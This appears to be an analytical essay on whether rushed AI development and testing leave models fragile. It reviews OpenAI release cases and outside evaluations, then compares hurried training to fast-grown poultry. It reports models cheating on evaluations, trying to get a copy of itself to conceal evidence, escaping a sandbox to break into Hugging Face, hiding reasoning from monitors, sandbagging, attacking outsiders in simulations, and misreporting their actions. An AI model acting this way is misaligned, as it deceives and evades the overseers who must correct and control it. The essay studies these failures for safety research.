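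The tests also changed. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues) analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012. After the switch to rapid releases, the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, but there were fewer testers, and they covered a narrower set of features on fewer platforms. Focusing on the riskiest features let them examine those more closely.

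Although people did most of the testing here, this is a reason for caution about automation, because a developer can report many more tests per day while covering fewer of the conditions in which a model might fail.

The Firefox studies compare versions from one organisation, which avoids many of the differences that make it hard to compare two companies. But they can't separate the effect of rapid releases from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. For example, the average number of active developers per month rose from 145 to 227, which might have hidden a loss of quality. The two later studies are not independent replications, since Khomh and Adams worked on both, and all three studies concern the same browser.

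Firefox also automatically sends Mozilla a report when it crashes. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice sends no such report, and the user and the developer may both miss the error. The Firefox results are therefore most relevant to obvious faults that a developer can patch quickly, and much less relevant to hidden fragility.

### When more time isn't enough

Sometimes testers can't trust a result even with a sound method and enough trials. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

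GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
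|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Another month of running the same tasks would have produced more data but also more cheating, and it wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating. Extra time would have helped only if METR had used it to design tasks that were harder to cheat on. METR still concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

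METR was partly reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems too. If a future model misbehaved much less, evaluators would have to ask whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. That worry has some basis, since OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says evaluators couldn't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

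METR wants evaluators to assess each company periodically, and considers this much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than a single check when a model is released. Companies use their most capable models internally, sometimes before the public can, so a check at release may come after some of the risk has arisen.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first attempt at such an assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have started one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down.

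The companies still had considerable control. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and could remove such information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

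A company could also train and release a model between two assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026, five months after the first ended. METR has also continued to evaluate individual models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

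## What the record of hurried and delayed AI releases shows

OpenAI has released some models after months of testing and others after days, and in September 2026 it cancelled one shortly before its launch. Its record is unusually well documented because its testers have talked to reporters and the company has published accounts of several of its mistakes. These cases give a fairly good picture of what hurried testers miss, but much less evidence about whether hurried training makes a model worse.

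### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Testers had six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises an April 2025 Financial Times investigation. One tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

If that recollection is right, a test of a few weeks would have missed those capabilities. But the recollection comes from one unnamed person, two years after the event. It also doesn't show whether the testers needed more attempts, which a bigger team could have made sooner, or more time to get to know the model.

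OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4 didn't prevent a public failure. In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a Bing chatbot that ran on an early version of the model. Within days the chatbot had insulted several people and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft found that it tended to go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions, and for a while limited conversations to five. The failure may reflect Microsoft's testing more than OpenAI's, since testing one version of a model doesn't protect people who use a different one.

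### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that GPT-4o's testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their work. They concluded from incomplete data that the model was safe enough to release. The paper also reported that an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do dangerous or illegal things.

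This is the clearest case of a short test missing something that a longer one found, but a complete analysis in May 2024 would probably not have stopped GPT-4o's launch. In August 2024 OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as just over the line between low and medium, and the company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models.

A more serious weakness took over a year to become public. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. The same day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

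A longer testing period before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 might not have revealed this weakness. A program can simulate a conversation of hundreds of messages in an afternoon, so finding the weakness depended more on thinking to try long conversations than on having extra weeks. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o several times by August 2025, so the weakness may not have been present at launch.

### o3

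By April 2025 some testers had only days to evaluate o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. They said that testing had become less thorough and that they lacked resources. According to The Decoder, people involved said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

Two of the complaints were about what OpenAI tested rather than how long the testing took. Someone planning a biological attack might first fine-tune a model on specialist texts, so testers can learn more about the worst case by doing the same. OpenAI had promised such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models.

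OpenAI had also tested checkpoints and then continued developing the models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Late changes can matter a lot. Tülu 3, for example, became easier to jailbreak in the last two stages of its post-training.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, defended the schedule, saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI cited the efficiency of its automated tests and noted that no agreed standard requires developers to test fine-tuned versions.

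METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to o3 for about three weeks before its release. It called its results preliminary because it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and it expected the model could do better with more effort. Hurried evaluations like this tend to underestimate a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, because testers haven't yet found the best way to use it.

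METR also found that o3 tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of its task attempts. Figures it published in June 2025 show that the model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (about 0.7%) on a larger set made up mostly of software tasks. A tester with time for only one set could have concluded either that o3 cheated often or that it almost never did.

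### The sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this happened, including the warnings that the company set aside.

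The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company's automated tests of behaviour generally showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off.

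None of the few staff who were uneasy about the model had explicitly named sycophancy, although colleagues had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at OpenAI were also working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave good scores more weight than the staff's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

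OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, and more time with the same tests might have made matters worse. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like sycophantic answers, so a trial with ten times as many users would have given OpenAI stronger evidence for a bad update. A few days spent following up the testers' unease might have helped. For example, OpenAI could have written a hundred prompts in which a user is plainly wrong and counted how often the model agreed.

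Haste could also have kept OpenAI from testing enough combinations of changes. OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes can also be combined. An update with five changes, for example, has 31 possible combinations of one or more, and testing each change separately and then all five together covers six. A team with more time could test some of the other 25, or release the changes one at a time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so it probably had limited time to do this, though its account doesn't say so.

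The episode partly supports the case for iterative deployment. Public use revealed within two days a problem that private testing had missed, and OpenAI could undo the update because it ran the model on its own machines. But the episode is also a warning to supporters of this approach, because users' ratings, which are one way of learning from use, helped cause the problem.

### A grading error found later

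OpenAI disclosed a different kind of training mistake in 2026 that had affected several GPT-5 models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the grader models could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Developers try to avoid grading a model's chain of thought because they read it to catch misbehaviour. If a model writes down a plan to cheat and the grader penalises the model for the plan, the model can score better either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both equally, but the second makes cheating harder to detect.

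OpenAI found the problem by building a system to search its past training runs for it. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of three of its models to graders in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood considers it good news that OpenAI also investigated whether its own error had made its models harder to monitor.

Extra weeks of ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the error, because it was in the training software, not the models' answers. Nobody has shown that a deadline caused it, but setting up and checking training takes time, and a rushed team may skip some of that work.

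### The Hugging Face incident and the training pause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the model was still in training.

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but on 12 May one left a note for others in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Artifactory became a message board as others found the notes. Two weeks later, an agent found a way to reach the internet through the same service. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the message board was or why it mattered.

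They fixed the flaws they knew about, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again with a new message board, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first warning.

The tests made this more likely. The agents were attempting 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from this hardest group. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

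OpenAI's haste in responding plausibly mattered here, since it restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong. A gap in its safeguards mattered at least as much. OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

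Too little training was probably not the cause. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly communicated without permission, tried to find hidden files and probed the systems around them, and training rewarded this behaviour. A shorter run might have produced a less capable model that cheated less.

OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, extend monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. Afterwards it allowed smaller experiments under stricter rules but held back its largest reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted one of them on 28 August, though that run was for future versions of Astra.

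### The slowed release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks. It was more resistant to jailbreaks and did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests of whether a model respects limits.

One of these tests grew out of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took some of the hardest cyberattack tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, made a serious attempt on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, the models encountered a warning or an access denial during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI wrote this second test after Astra's training had finished, so it can't have trained Astra to pass it.

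OpenAI attributes these gains to several long-running projects, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. How much the weeks of delay contributed is unknown.

Outside tests were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, put Astra in simulations of difficult cyberattack tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, the model attacked outsiders in the simulation. For example, it wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

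Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, sometimes for good reasons. The result would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it correctly judged that no real people were involved. But OpenAI also reports AISI's reply that other companies' models did real harm after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests had ranked Astra as better behaved than its predecessor. Both results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer that ran only its own tests would have seen only the favorable result, however long it spent on them.

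Another outside group, Apollo Research, had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing time was short and Astra often remarked that it might be in a test. These remarks appeared in about half of its samples at the highest setting.

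Even with the delay, one outside evaluator had only three days to test the model. OpenAI spent the delay mainly on its own safeguards. The length of a delay doesn't reliably indicate how much time any particular tester gets.

OpenAI also seems to have hurried its reporting of Astra's test results. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company had changed several benchmark figures within about a day of announcing the model. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had configured wrongly. Mistakes like these suggest that nobody had time to check the numbers before publication, though they don't make a model fragile.

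One clear step backwards was that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. It could also do badly on a test without being caught when told to. This could help to hide other weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed the problem at launch and said it was taking the trend seriously.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, raises the more basic objection that counting problems in everyday tasks can't support a general claim that a model is aligned. It makes the same criticism of Anthropic. Six days after the launch, OpenAI partly conceded the point by adding a warning to its safety document that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

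### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, less than three weeks after Astra. It planned to follow them in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported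 its actions accurately.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch to do this, but it lost less than it might have because it had launched a flagship model only weeks earlier and could keep selling it.

The case is awkward for supporters of iterative deployment, who assume that lessons from one model carry over to the next. OpenAI had spent the summer working on these two kinds of behaviour, and its next model was worse at both. October would have been four to just over eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. That leaves little time to learn from how people use a model before finishing its successor. But the company hasn't published how it trained GPT-6.1, so the cause could equally be a change in data or rewards.

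Academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem, and wanted evidence of improvement beyond those tests. A company could use a delay to look for the cause, which may take months, or to train the model until its scores improve, which may take days and could hide the fault without fixing it.

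Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car with brakes that sometimes fail. He also said that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group will behave. The message board in Artifactory is an example, since a tester who watched any one agent would have seen only a small part of what happened.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows how much time testers had in each case and the outcome. The last column is a judgement about whether more time would have helped.

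| Model | Time for testing | Known by the planned release | Came out later | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months | Some dangerous capabilities, after two months | An early version misbehaved in Bing | It apparently did |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About nine days | Safe enough, on incomplete data | Persuasion above the internal standard; weaker safeguards in long conversations | Yes for persuasion; long conversations needed a different test |
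| o3 (April 2025) | Days for some; about three weeks for METR | Cheating in 1–2% of attempts | Cheating in 30% of runs on research tasks | Probably, for estimates of its abilities |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Not published | Good scores, some uneasy testers | Sycophancy, within two days | Only if used to follow up the unease |
| Several GPT-5 models | Varied | Nothing about the grading error | Graders had seen the models' reasoning | Only with a tool to search training runs |
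| Research model (2026, internal) | No release planned | Message board and internet access, in late May | Break-in at Hugging Face in July | Yes, before restarting the tests |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Delayed by weeks; three days for Apollo | Attacks in 12% of AISI's simulations | More such attacks than earlier OpenAI models | Yes, for Apollo |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | Not published | Exceeded instructions and misreported actions | Never released | Tests caught the problem in time |

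The table is only weak evidence that haste caused the failures, even though testing seems to get shorter and failures worse from top to bottom. Each model came out once, on one schedule, so nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for six months or GPT-4 for nine days.

The models also became more capable over those three years. GPT-4 answered questions, while the model behind the Hugging Face incident could find unknown security flaws and work for days. A fault that would have produced strange text in 2023 could lead to a break-in by 2026, even if developers had tested both models equally well. Newer models are also harder to test. In a simulation of everyday programming work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester may learn less from three days with a model like that than from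 three days with GPT-4.

Public attention distorts the record further. Suppose developers release 20 models in a hurry and 20 without hurrying, and half of each group have a serious fault. Suppose also that reporters and former staff look harder at the hurried models, so the public learns about 80% of the faulty ones but only 20% of the faulty unhurried ones. The public then hears of eight faulty hurried models and two faulty unhurried ones, and haste appears to quadruple the risk even though it had no effect. Nearly all the cases here come from one company that reporters follow closely, and a quiet release by a smaller developer may have had worse faults that nobody wrote about.

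Developers also tend to delay the models that worry them, as FDA reviewers may do with drugs, and this creates a bias in the opposite direction. OpenAI slowed Astra down because it was the first model to reach the company's highest level of risk in cybersecurity. So if delayed models turn out to have more faults than others, that wouldn't mean the delay was useless.

### Missed faults and new ones

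The claim that haste leaves faults undiscovered withstands these objections better than the claim that haste creates them, because two of the cases, GPT-4o's persuasion score and the tester's recollection about GPT-4, compare shorter and longer testing of the same model. Apollo and METR both said that limited time had weakened their conclusions. Evaluators have some interest in asking for more time, but Apollo and METR were also admitting that their own results were less useful.

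Even so, in about half of the cases, lack of time was not the main problem. Sycophancy, problems in long conversations and the grading error all went unnoticed because nobody was running the right check. More time helps with such faults only if people spend it devising new tests or following up vague suspicions. Teams probably cut this work first when a launch date is close, because nobody can say in advance what they will find.

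No case includes two versions of one model trained on different schedules, so the record is weaker evidence on whether haste creates weaknesses. The closest comparisons are between a model and its successor. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that added training, and GPT-6.1 Astra, whose training had at least changed, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests. The research model learned to cheat during training that kept rewarding cheating. None of these faults seems to have come from ending training too soon.

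If haste caused any of these flaws, it probably did so through mistakes in the training setup. A hurried team might combine changes it has tested only separately, choose a reward without checking what it encourages, or give graders access to something they shouldn't see. Longer training would repeat such a mistake more often, so the extra time would have to go into checking the setup before the run begins.

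Some people inside the companies doubt that more time is enough. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Those delays come before or during training, when a developer can still change what the model learns.

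## How far the comparison between fast-grown animals and hurried models holds

We can't tell from the record of AI releases whether haste creates weaknesses, because no developer in it trained the same model on two schedules. Animal scientists have better evidence, because they have raised thousands of birds at different growth rates in the same building and found that the faster-growing ones usually walk worse. Whether these findings apply to models depends on what makes fast-growing chickens lame and whether anything similar happens in a model.

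### How to judge an analogy

An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things, points to a further feature of the first, and concludes that the second probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a weak example from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun, as Earth does, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but Reid had no evidence that they were enough to make a planet habitable.

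In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for each of the things compared. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect the items within one column, such as any effect that having a moon has on life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected an analogy once the second thing was known to lack an essential property of the first. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid, but by her standard the comparison failed when they learned that the total amount of heat can change.

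Under Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy, anyone arguing from one case to another must first explain exactly how the known similarities cause the further feature in the first case, then give reason to think the same kind of causal link could exist in the second. A difference between the cases counts against the argument only if it breaks that link. For example, models lack feathers, but this doesn't weaken the comparison with chickens because feathers don't make chickens lame.

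An analogy can show that an idea deserves testing or, which is much harder, serve as evidence that the idea is true. By his own description, Charles Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals for something close to the first purpose. He wrote that the analogy made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then checked whether natural selection explained a large number of facts.

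### What corresponds to what

Fast-growing birds have health problems for at least three reasons. Growth may leave them too little energy for other functions. Their bodies also become heavy before their skeletons mature. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) describes this as the main way that rapid growth harms the legs. Finally, breeders paid little attention to anything but production for decades.

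An argument that compares models to fast-grown animals has to rely on one of these causes. An animal's limited energy resembles a developer's limited budget, and breeders' neglect resembles narrow testing. The mismatch between weight and skeleton has no obvious counterpart, since a model's abilities don't press down on a part that is still growing.

The table lists the usual correspondences. A row counts as supported only if the two items play the same causal role.

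| Fast-grown animals | Hurried models | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Capability gained per month | False | Extra chips can speed up a run without changing the model, but faster growth changes the bird |
| Slaughter weight | Benchmark score | Supported | Both are easy to measure and help to decide when a product is ready |
| Legs, heart and immunity | Kinds of robustness | Doubtful | In both cases one can improve while another declines, but a model has no separate organ for each |
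| Feed energy | Computing power and staff time | Doubtful | Staff time is limited, but it is unclear how far capability and robustness compete inside a model |
| Sheltered barn | Test set | Supported | Success in familiar conditions only partly carries over to others |
| Breeding goal | Training and release criteria | Supported | Both determine which traits people reward |

The difference in the first row weakens the comparison most because it concerns speed. A developer with twice as many chips can train the same model in about half the time, but a farmer can't raise the same chicken in half the time.

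The barn fits the comparison better than it may seem to. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, describe how Aviagen, the breeding company where they work, keeps its most valuable birds on very clean farms to protect them from disease. Because ordinary farms are dirtier, the company has also raised the birds' siblings in less hygienic barns since 2000, and it breeds only from families that do well in both.

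Somewhat different genes make broilers heavy in clean and dirty barns. The genetic correlation between weight in the two conditions is only 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 would mean that the same genes were best in both. At 0.5, families whose genes put them one standard deviation above average in the clean barn would, on average, be only half a standard deviation above average in the dirty one. Similarly, an image model's accuracy on familiar photographs predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones well but not perfectly.

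### Breeding, rearing and training

A single training run is not much like breeding, because it changes the weights of one model, while breeders change a population over many generations. According to Neeteson and colleagues, an improvement takes about four years to pass from the core breeding flock to ordinary farms.

Choosing between training recipes is closer to breeding. Developers try many recipes, keep those that score well and build the next model on them. Such trials took most of the computing power for Olmo 3's post-training. If developers judge recipes by benchmark scores alone, robustness can decline gradually from one model to the next, even if every training run is long.

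A single training run is more like rearing one bird, so the relevant experiments change how fast an animal grows without changing its genes. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reviews several. In one, researchers limited the feed of a fast-growing breed, which reduced growth from 66 to 48 g a day and improved the birds' walking. In another, a low-energy diet reduced growth from 52 to 47 g a day, and fewer birds had twisted legs.

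Fish provide an even closer parallel to a compressed schedule. *Perturbations in growth trajectory due to early diet affect age‐related deterioration* (Lee, Monaghan and Metcalfe, 2015) reports an experiment in which young sticklebacks caught up in size with normally fed fish after a brief change in diet. Those that caught up fastest lost their swimming endurance fastest during the breeding season. Anyone who measured the fish only when they caught up would have missed this decline.

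Faster growth doesn't always do such harm, though. *Single housing of juveniles accelerates early-stage growth but extends adult lifespan* reports the opposite result in killifish. Slowing growth can also do harm at the wrong time. Feeding young broilers less reduces deaths from heart failure, but *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* advises against it in the first two weeks, when the skeleton is rapidly taking up minerals.

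The comparison still holds, but the difference between breeding and training divides it into two parts. Breeding experiments are relevant to how developers choose training recipes, and feeding experiments are relevant to how they run the recipe they chose. Lameness caused by 50 years of breeding is therefore not evidence about a training run that ended a month early.

### Longer training and less tolerance

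The evidence on catastrophic overtraining suggests that longer pretraining can make models less tolerant of later changes to their weights. If slower growth makes birds sturdier, the comparison would predict the opposite. Springer and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as developers make models smaller to run them more cheaply.

A defender of the comparison could argue that a developer who cuts pretraining short is more like a farmer who slaughters a bird young than one who makes it grow fast. Younger broilers are less often lame, so this version of the comparison would predict that shorter training leaves a model more tolerant, as several experiments found.

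The prediction now matches the result, but the causes differ. A broiler's legs get worse with age because the bird gets heavier, while a model's lower tolerance seems to come largely from how developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run. By Hesse's standard, similar outcomes with different causes don't support each other. If people can also rearrange the analogy to fit either result, it makes no real prediction.

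This objection is strongest for pretraining. In post-training, Olmo 3's safety score rose with longer reinforcement learning, as the original comparison would suggest. But the causes differ here too, because the model was learning to refuse requests, and slow growth in birds involves no such learning.

### Capability and robustness rising together

GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its less capable predecessor on OpenAI's tests, which suggests that greater capability doesn't always come at the expense of robustness.

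Neeteson and colleagues plotted Aviagen's estimates of its chickens' genetic merit for weight and leg strength from 2005 to 2022. Among chickens hatched in the same year, those with genes for higher weight tended to have genes for weaker legs. But the averages for both traits improved over the 18 years because the company selected for both.

A growing budget can have the same effect at an AI company. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort one year and spends seven on capability and three on robustness. The next year it has 14 units and spends nine on capability and five on robustness. Both improve, although in either year another unit for capability would have meant one fewer for robustness. Comparing a model with its successor therefore can't rule out a conflict between capability and robustness. Researchers would have to compare models that the developer made at the same time with the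 same resources.

Aviagen's figures are its own estimates for its own birds, and other evidence is less encouraging. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* cites an analysis in which each one-unit genetic improvement in body weight was expected to lower walking ability by 0.27 units. Lisiecka and colleagues conclude that growth conflicts with some measures of bone quality but not with others. They say it is still unclear how far better breeding can make up for continued selection for fast growth and large breasts.

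### Repairing a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can patch or withdraw it, whereas a lame chicken can't be regrown. After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version. When a breeder corrects a fault, farmers may wait four years to benefit.

By Bartha's test, how much this difference matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Being able to repair a weakness doesn't prevent it, so the difference is irrelevant to whether haste makes models fragile. But it matters a great deal when judging whether haste is worth the risk, because a weakness does less harm if the developer can fix it quickly. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, and it doesn't help with a weakness that nobody has noticed.

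Another difference puts the developer at a disadvantage. Copies of a model are identical, so a fault in one is in all of them, whereas birds vary, and most of them may walk well even in a bad flock.

### What carries over

Two parts of the comparison still hold despite these objections. One is that rewarding only visible traits lets others decline. Rauw notes that selection for production is most likely to harm traits outside the breeding goal, because nobody has recognised their importance. Breeders have since broadened their goals. By 2013, broiler companies gave welfare-related traits 18% to 33% of the total weighting when choosing birds, according to a survey that Neeteson and colleagues cite.

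New problems still appear in broilers. Recent ones include "wooden breast", a disorder of the breast muscle, and "white striping", which inspectors can see only after slaughter. Genes explain little of the variation in wooden breast, but breeders could select against it once they began recording it. Neeteson and colleagues cite a study in which selection could raise breast yield by 1.2% while reducing wooden breast by 9.2%.

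The same causal link exists in AI development, where OpenAI missed sycophancy because none of its launch tests measured it. The link doesn't depend on any biological similarity, since anyone who chooses by one score may lose something that the score leaves out.

The comparison also holds in that weaknesses show under challenge. Rauw describes a natural outbreak of two bacterial diseases in which turkeys bred for fast growth died more often than turkeys from an unselected line. Similarly, some image classifiers seem robust until researchers use a stronger attack.

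Aviagen's use of siblings suggests a remedy that AI developers could apply more easily. A breeder has to expose siblings to disease because exposing the best birds themselves would put them at risk. A developer can copy a model, then fine-tune, quantize or attack the copy without harming the original. The developer could then choose training recipes by how well the models perform both before and after such treatment.

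For both of the remaining points, haste matters mainly if it leads developers to test for fewer things. A hurried developer might avoid the problem by testing broadly, and a patient one would still have it if the tests were narrow. The comparison with animals is therefore a good reason to look for neglected weaknesses in hurried models, but it is hardly evidence that they exist.

### Telling a budget conflict from neglect

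A hurried model may be fragile simply because its developer neglected robustness, in which case a little attention would fix it. Or the two goals may really conflict, so that making the model more robust would make it much less capable. The evidence from poultry is mixed. *Trade-off between growth and immune function* (van der Most, de Jong and colleagues, 2011) estimates that selecting for growth reduces immune function by about 0.8 standard deviations. The University of Groningen's summary of that research, *Low disease resistance due to rapid growth in farm animals* (2010), concludes that breeders should be able to avoid the loss by selecting for both traits. But Rauw cites chickens selected for a strong antibody response that, after 20 generations, were 20% lighter than those selected for a weak one.

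Traits can also conflict when resources are plentiful. Pick, Hatakeyama and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial selection reveals the role of transcriptional constraints*, bred quail for either large or small eggs and gave them all unlimited food. The large-egg birds produced fewer antibodies in response to a foreign protein. Even the males, which lay no eggs, showed this effect, so a lack of energy probably wasn't the cause. The researchers suggest that the same genetic controls affect both egg production and immunity. The equivalent in a model would be a built-in link, where the weight changes that improve one ability also weaken a defence.

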